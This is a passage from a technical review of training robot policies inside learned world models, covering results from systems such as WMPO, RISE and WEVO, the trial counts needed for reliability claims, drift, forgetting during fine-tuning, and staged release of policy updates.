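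Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *WMPO*, describe a typical system. Their world model takes the last 4 frames and a chunk of 8 actions, and generates the next 8 frames:

$$\hat I_{i:i+8} \sim p_\phi\big(I_{i-4:i},\; a_{i:i+8}\big)$$

They trained it first on a large public collection of robot recordings, then on 128 attempts by the policy they wanted to improve. The policy practises in five steps:

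1. Load the first frames of a real attempt. The policy chooses 8 actions, the world model generates 8 frames, and the two alternate until the episode reaches its maximum length.
2. Repeat this from the same first frames. The episodes differ because the policy samples its actions at random.
3. Score each episode with a second network, trained on the real attempts. An episode counts as a success if any stretch of 8 frames looks like the end of a finished task.
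4. Update the policy with GRPO, and discard groups in which every episode had the same outcome.
5. Run the improved policy on the robot, train the world model further on the new recordings, and start again.

Step 2 works because a world model, like a physics simulator, can reload the same start as often as training requires.

### A simulator without laws of motion

A physics simulator needs an engineer to supply shapes and masses, but a world model doesn't. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), a new task requires only a starting image and an instruction, and GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, judges the result. Cloth therefore takes no more work to set up than a wooden block. In *RISE*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to put clothes into a backpack and zip it up, a task that a simulator for rigid bodies can't represent.

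A world model trained on video learns which images tend to follow which, but nothing in it enforces mechanics. A generated cup may therefore pass through the table, disappear behind the gripper or stick to fingers that never closed on it. Video also doesn't record forces, so a policy gets no direct signal when it presses too hard.

Some systems therefore use a physics simulator for part of the prediction. In *WEVO*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk up to objects and carry them. A conventional simulator and the robot's balance controller compute how its 43 joints move, and the video model generates only what the robot's camera would show. This division is sensible because engineers know the robot's body exactly but not the objects it will meet.

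### How small errors grow

Each generated frame becomes an input for the next prediction, so errors carry over. They can also grow, since a hand that is slightly out of place touches the cup differently and sends it somewhere else. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each chunk misplaces an object by 1 millimetre and also enlarges the error already there by 10%. After *k* chunks the error is

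$$e_k = 1.1\, e_{k-1} + 1$$

| Imagined chunks in a row | Error in the illustration |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 mm |
| 5 | 6 mm |
| 10 | 16 mm |
| 20 | 57 mm |
| 30 | 164 mm |

In Zhu and colleagues' real-robot task, the robot must fit a square over a stick with 5 millimetres of clearance. At the rate in the table, predictions would be useless for this task after five chunks. The researchers add a little noise to the input frames during training to make their model less sensitive to its own flaws. They report generating videos hundreds of frames long without noticeable loss of quality, though a sharp video can still show the wrong outcome.

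*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives how far ahead a policy can safely plan in a flawed model. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcomes in any one step, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. The model may rank two policies in the wrong order, but the error can't exceed ε in both the model and reality as long as the planning horizon is at most

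$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The horizon is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that affect the result under a discount factor γ. With ε = 1 and an error δ of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps, about ten times as far, requires cutting the error a hundredfold, to 0.01%. The formula covers the worst case and assumes a finite number of situations, so a world model may do better in practice.

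### Success that exists only in the model

Training searches for actions with high imagined rewards, and some actions earn them only because the model is wrong. Suppose a careful grasp succeeds 60% of the time, both in reality and in the model. A quick pinch at the rim of the cup succeeds only 10% of the time in reality, but 90% of the time in the model, because the recordings contain few dropped cups. Training replaces the careful grasp with the pinch, so the success rate rises to 90% in the model but falls to 10% in reality.

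*WoVR* (2026) describes how errors build up early in long imagined episodes. The video drifts away from what would really happen and eventually shows a convincing success where the robot would have failed. This resembles reward hacking, but a better reward model wouldn't prevent it, because the generated video does show a finished task and even a perfect judge would approve it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if one policy performs better than another in the model but worse in reality. The paper proves that this is almost unavoidable. Unless the model predicts that all policies perform equally well or orders them exactly as they rank in reality, any sufficiently rich set of policies contains such a pair. This holds even if the set is restricted to nearly optimal policies. The practical risk depends on how large these reversals are and whether training finds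 them.

A weak world model can cancel the benefit of imagined practice. Yang and colleagues' robot sorted coloured bricks from a moving conveyor with 35% success before imagined practice and 70% after practising in their full world model. When they left out the world model's pre-training on large robot datasets, success after practice was only 15%. With 20 trials per version, the fall from 35% to 15% could be chance, but practice clearly did not produce the gain seen with the full model.

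### Results on physical robots

Reported figures show how much real data four systems used for each task. The column headed "Same recordings, no world model" shows the best alternative that learned from the same real recordings without practicing in a world model.

| System and tasks | Real recordings per task | Before | Same recordings, no world model | With world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMPO: square over a stick | 200 demonstrations, 128 attempts | 53% | 60% (DPO) | 70% |
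| RISE: bricks, backpack, box | 2,286 to 3,063 demonstrations, 507 to 610 attempts | 33% | 50% (RECAP) | 88% |
| WEVO: three tasks with walking | 20 attempts | 23% | 48% (offline reinforcement learning) | 75% |
| World-Env: four toy-tidying tasks | 10 trajectories | 25% | – | 43% |

RISE has the strongest result. It separates the prediction of frames from the judgement of progress. One network generates the views from three cameras, and a value function, which starts from π0.5, scores them. The advantage of an action chunk is the average value of the predicted frames minus the value of the current one:

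$$A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} V(\hat o_{t+k}) - V(o_t)$$

The policy then learns with advantage labels, as in RECAP, but with ten levels instead of two. RISE succeeded in 53 of 60 trials, compared with 30 for a version of RECAP trained on the same data, a gap too large to be chance. Training that version for longer didn't close the gap. However, it lacked RECAP's special pre-training, as did the versions in the other groups' comparisons described earlier.

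WEVO used no demonstrations from an operator. Its policy first learned from 200 simulated demonstrations per task. The researchers then recorded 10 successful and 10 failed attempts on the real robot and used them to adapt the world model. The policy practised in that model for 480 episodes of up to a minute each, or at most eight hours per task. It then succeeded in 45 of 60 real trials, compared with 29 for a policy trained directly on the same 20 recordings.

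The other two results are weaker. WMPO's trained policy succeeded in five more of 30 trials than its starting policy, which could be chance. *World-Env* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025; later renamed RehearseVLA) improved success rates on all four of its tasks, but the trained policy still failed more than half the time on two of them and succeeded only half the time on the others.

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to longer tasks. It reports an average gain of 16.7 percentage points over supervised fine-tuning on six real-world tasks. Success at packing a phone, which has four stages, rose from 30% to 75%.

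World models also did better than physics simulators in two direct comparisons. In *World-Gymnast*, policies trained in the world model beat simulator-trained ones on three of four real tasks. In WEVO, reinforcement learning in the simulator lowered average success on the real robot from 23% to 10%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to visual differences between the simulator and the real room, which remained even though they had built the simulated scene from images of that room. RL-Co, in the previous section, gained a good deal from a cruder simulator, but it kept training on real demonstrations throughout. WEVO's simulator run did not, so the comparison is better evidence about practising without real images than about simulators in general.

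### Results in simulation

Many tests of world models use a physics simulator in place of a real robot and its surroundings, and the world model learns to imitate the simulator. This makes large comparisons practical, but the world model only has to reproduce the simulator's simplified contacts and lighting.

Zhu and colleagues used this arrangement to vary the number of "real" attempts on four tasks, with 128 test starts for each.

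| Attempts available per task | GRPO on the attempts themselves | DPO on the attempts | WMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 33.2% | 37.3% | 47.1% |
| 1,280 | 37.1% | 42.4% | 57.6% |

The starting policy succeeded 33.6% of the time. When a square jammed, the policy kept pushing until time ran out. After training inside the world model, it sometimes lifted the jammed square, realigned it and tried again, although no demonstration showed this.

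World-Env started with five demonstrations per task on LIBERO and raised average success from 74.9% to 79.6%. RIPT-VLA, which trains in the simulator itself, reached 79.2% from the same demonstrations, so the world model was about as useful as the simulator it copied. However, Xiao and colleagues trained World-Env's world model on extra attempts in that simulator, so the experiment doesn't show that five demonstrations are enough.

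### Testing the remedies

**Short imagined episodes.** RISE generates at most two chunks in a row from a recorded situation, so errors have little time to grow. WoVR starts some of its imagined episodes near decisive moments, such as just before contact, instead of at the beginning of the task. WoVR+ divides a long task into stages and trains on each one separately.

In *WISE*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also choose where to practise. A small network uses the camera images to identify moments when the robot is about to interact with something. In simulation, practising only at these moments led to 68.3% success, compared with 60.4% for practising everywhere and 59.1% for practising at the same number of random moments. It took 2.6 GPU-hours instead of 11.5. On four tasks with a physical robot, WISE raised π0's average success from 60% to 77.5%, and from 42.5% to 68.8% when the researchers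 changed the layout, the lighting, the surrounding objects or the wording of the instruction.

Short episodes rarely reach the end of the task, so a learned value function has to estimate how the attempt would have ended. Zhu and colleagues therefore generate whole episodes, arguing that rewards for short stretches are hard to define and easy to hack. WEVO's episodes also cover whole attempts, and its policy improved greatly, so short episodes are a sound precaution but not a requirement. However, WEVO depended on a reward for progress at every moment, and success dropped from 75% to 45% when the researchers rewarded only the final outcome.

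**Uncertainty estimates.** WISE generates the future of each candidate action twice. It discards a group of candidates if the two runs rank them too differently, their scores vary too much, or they all score about the same. This catches predictions that depend on chance in the generator, but not mistakes the generator makes every time, such as a cup that always sticks to the fingers. This remedy currently has the least evidence behind it. The paper's ablations test the choice of moments and the parts of the reward but not this filter, so its contribution is unknown. Yang and colleagues list uncertainty-aware prediction as future work.

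**Training the world model on failures.** A world model trained only on successful demonstrations has no examples of what happens after a missed grasp. Xiao and colleagues trained one version of their world model on demonstrations alone and another on demonstrations plus attempts by the policy, which included random disturbances and many failures. In simulation, the policy's average success rate after practice was 65.9% with the demonstration-only version and 79.6% with the version that included the policy's attempts.

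WEVO collected failures more cheaply, in simulation. A simulated robot grasped at more than 100 household objects with deliberately inaccurate aim, and the dataset kept every slip and collision. Eleven hours of simulated grasping and walking improved the world model's predictions on all three tasks. Average success on the real robot was 75% with this data and 63% without it, a difference of seven trials out of 60 that could be due to chance.

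RISE and WISE both keep real data in training. Each RISE training batch combines imagined actions with recorded ones. In a test on brick sorting, the policy succeeded in 10 of 20 trials when 60% of the batch was recorded data, but in only 1 of 20 when the share was 10%. With 90% recorded data it succeeded in 6, probably because it had too little opportunity to learn anything new. As a related safeguard, WISE trains its policy only on actions that start in a real situation and uses generated frames only to score them.

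As a policy improves, it takes actions that are rare in the recordings, and the world model's predictions become less reliable. WoVR, described by Zhou and colleagues, addresses this by running the improved policy on the robot for a limited number of attempts and training the world model on them as well before policy training continues. *VLAW* (2026) alternates in the same way but trains its policy to imitate only the successful imagined attempts. When Zhu and colleagues repeated their cycle in simulation with 128 new attempts each time, the success rate kept rising, while repeated rounds of DPO were unstable.

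Real trials are also the only direct way to detect when a policy is exploiting the world model's errors. Chen and colleagues tested their policy on the robot every other round and found that imagined and real success rose together. If imagined success rises while real success stalls, the policy is probably learning to exploit the model's errors, and further practice in the same model will make this worse.

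### How much real practice this saves

None of these papers compares training in a world model with well-tuned training on a physical robot, starting from the same policy and using the same amount of robot time. RISE comes closest. It also trained π0.5 with PPO and with DSRL, for which it used 80 real episodes. DSRL lowered success on all three tasks, and PPO lowered it on two. Both methods have worked well elsewhere, so these runs are a weak basis for comparison. The amount of robot data also differed, since RISE itself used more than 500 recorded attempts per task.

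Only the simulated WMPO experiment varies the amount of data. WMPO with 128 attempts did at least as well as DPO with 1,280, which suggests that it needs a tenth as many attempts. But DPO and GRPO gained little from the extra attempts, and neither is among the methods that learn quickly on real robots, such as EXPO-FT. The difference would probably be smaller against a stronger competitor.

WEVO and RISE show on hardware that a world model can get much more out of the same recordings, but researchers still have to collect those recordings. WEVO's 20 recordings per task had to include 10 successes, and the starting policy succeeded only 40%, 20% and 10% of the time on the three tasks. At those rates, 10 successes take about 25, 50 and 100 attempts. The researchers threw away the surplus failures, which could also have trained the world model.

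Imagined practice also replaces robot time with computing. For each task, RISE took about three days on eight H100s to adapt the frame predictor and a day on eight GPUs to train the value function. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, this costs about $2,300 per task, on top of about $8,000 for pre-training that later tasks can share. A round of real box assembly cost an estimated $4,200 to $11,200 in operators' wages, so a world model pays for itself if it replaces one such round. It is unclear whether it can replace a round for a policy that already succeeds 95% of the time, because the policy's remaining failures are rare in the recordings, and a world model predicts rare events worst.

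## Testing whether the fine-tuned policy is better

Rare failures are hard to practise on and hard to count. A policy that fails once in 50 attempts and one that fails once in 1,000 will usually both get through an afternoon of box assembly without a mistake, but over a year of unattended work the first will need help twenty times as often. Telling them apart takes far more trials than most papers report.

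### How many trials a reliability claim needs

If a policy fails with probability *f* in each trial, it succeeds *n* times in a row with probability $(1-f)^n$. After such a run, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *f* at which the run would have had only a 5% chance:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Dong and colleagues report 30 successes in 30 trials for each task, which gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate. Showing a higher success rate takes many more trials. The table uses two attempt lengths: 12.8 seconds, the average for Humanoid's trained tote-lifting policy, and 5 to 15 minutes, the range for the long tasks of Amin and colleagues. The times in the table exclude resets, which would add to all of them.

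| Success rate to show | Trials without a failure | At 12.8 seconds each | At 5 to 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 6 minutes | 2 to 7 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 1 hour | 25 to 75 hours |
| 99.9% | About 3,000 | 11 hours | 250 to 750 hours |

(Some papers use a stricter two-sided bound. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a lower bound on the success rate of 83.2%, where the formula above gives 86%.)

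A policy that meets the target can easily fail this test. If it fails once in 2,000 attempts, half the failure rate allowed by a 99.9% target, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, supporting the same claim takes about 4,700 trials. At a 99.9% success rate, an automatic detector that wrongly rejects 1% of successes would also report about ten false failures for every real one, so a person has to check the video of each reported failure.

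Comparing two policies takes many trials too. For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar p$, the number of trials per policy is roughly

$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

A test with a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of finding a real one needs about 356 trials per policy to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one, as *Physical AI* also calculates. Most tests on physical robots use 10 to 60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026). With 10 trials and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials per task, which reduces the margin to about 10 points. Many of the differences in earlier sections could therefore be due to chance.

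Engineers can save trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but they need a test designed for that. Someone who checks an ordinary test after every trial, and stops when it looks significant, will find false improvements far more than 5% of the time. Snyder and colleagues avoid this with a running score *X* that starts at 1. In each round, both policies make one attempt and receive marks $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$ between 0 and 1. The software then updates the score:

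$$X \leftarrow X\,\big(1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big)$$

The software sets ξ, a number between 0 and 1, using only the results of earlier rounds. If the new policy is no better, *X* doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the engineer checks. The engineer therefore stops the test when *X* reaches 20 and concludes that the new policy is better. With ξ fixed at 0.5, *X* reaches 20 after eight rounds in which only the new policy succeeds, if there are no rounds in which only the old one does.

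On recorded data that included over 4,500 real trials, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests. Scoring partial success distinguished policies faster than recording only success or failure. The reduction is smaller when both policies are very reliable, because a round in which both succeed leaves *X* unchanged.

### When trials are not independent

The formulas above assume that every trial has the same chance of failure and that outcomes are independent. Real trials share a camera, an operator and a batch of objects, so their outcomes can be correlated. Suppose an engineer runs 3,000 trials in 30 sessions of 100, and the outcomes within a session have a correlation of 0.05. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 99 × 0.05, which leaves the equivalent of about 500 independent trials.

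Conditions can also change between tests. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024), a shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting positions. After the laboratory was reorganised, the same policy failed all 8 trials from the same positions.

A long demonstration is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Amin and colleagues report 13 hours of espresso-making, which would be 156 attempts at five minutes a drink. Even if every attempt had succeeded, the failure rate could still be almost 2%, and the result would apply only to one machine in one room. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that for claims about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters more than the number of trials. A hundred attempts with one new mug provide very little evidence about mugs in general.

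### Drift and the concurrent baseline

Drift is a gradual change in the conditions during training or testing. It accounted for the whole rise in reward in the Humanoid run described earlier, where the reward of the frozen starting policy rose as much as that of the policy in training. If *R* is the average reward at the start ($t_0$) or the end ($t_1$) of training, the apparent gain has two parts:

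$$R_{\text{new}}(t_1) - R_{\text{old}}(t_0) = \big(R_{\text{new}}(t_1) - R_{\text{old}}(t_1)\big) + \big(R_{\text{old}}(t_1) - R_{\text{old}}(t_0)\big)$$

The first bracket is the improvement in the policy, and the second is drift. In this run the improvement was about zero and the drift about 0.15. Drift can also hide a real improvement. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) lists worn gripper pads, a shifted camera mount and warmer motors as causes of drift. It adds that a loose camera needs repair, while repeated failure on an unfamiliar kind of cap may call for more training.

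Running the old policy in a tenth of the episodes, as Humanoid does, is enough to watch for drift, but it makes for an imprecise final comparison. With 1,000 episodes and success rates near 70%, the margin of error on the difference is about 9.5 points for a 90-to-10 split and 5.7 points for an even one. The final test should therefore alternate the policies. The following procedure combines the advice of Kress-Gazit and colleagues with the hardware protocols of *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) and Luo and colleagues, who tested the drawer-opening policies described in the section on feedback:

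1. Before the first trial, write down what counts as success, which number will decide the comparison, and when the test will stop.
2. Freeze the starting policy and the new one. If possible, include several separately trained copies of the new one, in case a single training run was lucky.
3. Set up the scene to match a reference photograph laid over the live camera image.
4. Run every policy once from this start, in random order. The person who judges the outcomes doesn't know which policy is running.
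5. Move to the next start and repeat until the stopping rule applies.
6. Compare the policies within rounds. Rounds in which both succeed or both fail don't favour either.

Luo and colleagues ran 120 such rounds. In 26 of them, only the policy trained on the reward model Robometer pulled the wrong drawer, and in 9, only the policy trained on the simulator's check did. If both policies were equally prone to this mistake, a split at least this uneven would occur about six times in 1,000. Each of the three Robometer-trained copies made more of these mistakes than any of the three trained on the simulator's check, so a single unlucky training run can't explain the difference.

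The written definition of success has to be precise. Three researchers in Kress-Gazit's group watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called the trial a failure and one called it a success. People can judge trials consistently when they answer detailed questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), researchers rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials and had to update only five.

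### What to record besides success

Two policies with the same success rate can cost very different amounts to run. Throughput should count only successful completions and include the time lost to retries and rescues. Humanoid's ring-picking robot, for example, can miss a grasp and try again without failing the task, so the company records both the share of grasps that succeed and the number of rings moved per hour. Evaluators should record how long interventions last as well as how many occur per hour, because a ten-minute takeover uses more of an operator's time than a nudge.

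The test should also record the peak force and how often the force limit stops the arm, because policies trained for speed may hit things harder even as they succeed more often.

Failures differ in severity, which a single failure count doesn't show. Humanoid counts a handover as a failure if the robot runs out of time or reports a pick that it didn't make. A timeout only delays the customer, but in a warehouse a false report could send an empty box down the line. Serious accidents deserve a separate record, even if there are few of them.

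Evaluators can find where attempts go wrong by answering a list of yes-or-no questions about each trial. Kress-Gazit and colleagues used such a list to evaluate a robot that flips a pancake and serves it on a plate. One policy succeeded in 4 of 23 trials, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, so only the serving needed work. Another succeeded in 11 of 17 trials and collided with something in 2, which the success rate alone wouldn't show. Software can answer some of these questions from the robot's own recordings, such as whether the hand was above a set height whenever it touched the bowl.

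The choice of starting positions can decide the result. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies, which succeeded 72% and 80% of the time overall. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from another. A test should include awkward starts, such as an object on its side or a shirt fold that has already partly gone wrong, and report the results for them separately. Reward training may not help much with these starts. In *Learning to Fold*, only human corrections reliably taught the real robot to recover from unfamiliar situations. The same policy worked surprisingly well when the camera was moved or the lighting changed, probably because the training data included deliberate variation in both.

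### Whether fine-tuning narrows the model

A foundation model is valuable because it can do many things, and practising one task might make it worse at the others. Humanoid's handover robot practised only with water bottles, but its throughput also rose by 40% on snack cans and 13% on small soft bags. Throughput rose less on the bags partly because the robot already handled them well, and partly because they need a different grasp, which it hadn't practised with the bottles. The robot still obeyed instructions about which arm to use, although training had never rewarded this. These hardware results are encouraging, but the model's original demonstrations had already included the cans and bags.

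*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with supervised fine-tuning in a simulated pick-and-place task. The supervised model was trained on 16,000 demonstrations, and adding more no longer helped. The two methods did about equally well under familiar conditions, but PPO did 42.6% better with new objects and tables. PPO's advantage was largest when objects started in new places or moved during the attempt, and it had no advantage when only the appearance of the scene changed. The supervised policy sometimes kept trying to grasp an object it already held, a situation missing from its demonstrations. The demonstrations came from a motion planner and may have been less varied than human ones, so the comparison could overstate PPO's advantage.

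The improvement from fine-tuning doesn't extend to different tasks. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning preserved a model's earlier skill at unfamiliar tasks but added little to it. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), PPO training changed a standard π0.5's success rates by at most 4 points on tests with swapped objects or changed tasks.

Fine-tuning can also make a policy forget earlier tasks, and how much it forgets depends heavily on the type of training. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on one task after another with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, without returning to earlier tasks. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction, the product of two thin matrices, so that $W = W_0 + BA$. On one LIBERO suite, success on earlier tasks fell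 by an average of 0.3 points, while success on tasks the model never practised rose from 51.5% to 57.1%. With supervised fine-tuning, success on earlier tasks fell by 78.7 points.

Hu and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning on the policy's own attempts only reweights what the policy already does, whereas supervised training forces a larger change because it raises the probability of demonstrated actions, even those the policy would almost never have chosen.

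Reinforcement learning alone didn't protect the model, however. Without LoRA, earlier tasks lost 40.9 points, and average success ended at 7.3%, far below its starting level. This looks like a general collapse of training, which Humanoid's results show isn't inevitable when PPO trains a whole model. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a similar collapse in VPT, a model that learned to play Minecraft from videos. When its developers removed the penalty for departing from the original model, reinforcement learning improved the policy at first and then ruined it.

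Researchers also disagree about how much supervised training makes models forget. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that large models forget little. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, found the opposite on physical robots. They trained π0.5 on five single-arm tasks in turn, and its average score at the end was 31.4 out of 100, compared with 86.9 for models trained on one task each. They argue that simulated tasks resemble one another too closely and may have appeared in the models' pre-training data.

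Mixing in old recordings prevented most of the damage. It raised Zhu and colleagues' average score to 97.2, and in further tests, keeping 2% of the old episodes was enough to avoid forgetting. In *RECALL* (2026), a model trained only on new examples of recovering from mistakes had a 56.4% success rate on tasks it had already mastered, compared with 95.6% when the researchers mixed in old data. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports a fall from 90.8% to 16.6% on earlier tasks after training on expert demonstrations of new ones. To counter this, the model records its own attempts at the old tasks before training on the new ones.

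The main risk of forgetting therefore comes from training a policy to imitate new data without mixing in old data. This matters for methods that learn from operators' corrections. The evidence that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting comes mostly from simulators, and Humanoid's hardware tests covered only a few abilities. Most forgetting is harmless in a robot that only lifts totes, but a robot that takes spoken instructions needs its other skills tested after every round of training.

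### Extrapolating a training curve

The tote results show how uncertain Humanoid's extrapolation to full reliability (see the section on simulators) still is. Four days of practice cut the failure rate from 22.4% to 1.1%. If failures kept falling at the same exponential rate, the robot would reach a 99.9% success rate after about three more days.

But another curve fits the same two figures. Suppose 0.5% of attempts fail for reasons that practice can't fix, such as a cracked tote or a blocked camera. Success would again rise from 77.6% to 98.9% in four days, but then level off at 99.5%. After two days, the curves would differ by less than one percentage point, so telling them apart then would take thousands of trials.

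Progress may also slow, because a robot with 99.9% success has only about a tenth as many failures to learn from as one with 98.9%. The company's other two tasks are further from the goal.

The extrapolation is a reasonable hypothesis about what more practice might achieve, but it isn't evidence of reliability. Humanoid could test it on totes with a few more days of training and 3,000 trials. The trials would take about 11 hours, plus resets.

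### Releasing an update

A company can't repeat months of testing for every new version, so it has to find bad versions early and limit the harm from any it misses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on the field, describes a staged release that suits robots with some changes:

1. **Test on held-out conditions.** Keep some starts, objects and instructions out of both training and the choice of which version to release. If ten versions each fail 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that at least one scores 30 out of 30, so the winner needs a fresh test. Include past failures, tasks that used to work and ordinary variation, and alternate the new version with the one now in use.
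2. **Run the new version in the background.** In this "shadow mode", the old policy moves the robot while the new one only computes what it would do. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), this stage accounted for 40% of the faults found before release, all of which isolated tests had missed. It can reveal delays, crashes and dangerous commands, but not whether the new policy would finish the task, because the camera keeps showing the results of the old policy's actions.
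3. **Supervise a trial on site.** Start at reduced speed with an operator ready to stop the robot, and decide beforehand which events end the trial.
4. **Release to a few robots first.** Leave the others on the old version as a concurrent baseline. Ten tote-lifting robots make 3,000 attempts in just over an hour, while ten robots that assemble a box every ten minutes need 50 hours.
5. **Prepare a rollback.** Keep the old version on every robot and practise switching back. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), researchers deliberately released worsened versions of a robot's skills. Without a test before release, these cost an average of 14.5% of the reward until further training recovered it. One policy in that experiment switched back when performance fell by more than 15%, which is too insensitive for a reliable robot. A drop from 99.9% to 99% success means ten times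 as many failures, so the trigger should count failures, takeovers and force stops.
6. **Retest after each update.** Trials of an earlier version don't count towards the new one, and an update may also require a new safety assessment. A fleet can keep collecting episodes and training all the time, but its working policy should change only at intervals long enough for these tests. A new camera, gripper or room calls for a retest too, because it can make a policy fail without any change to its weights.
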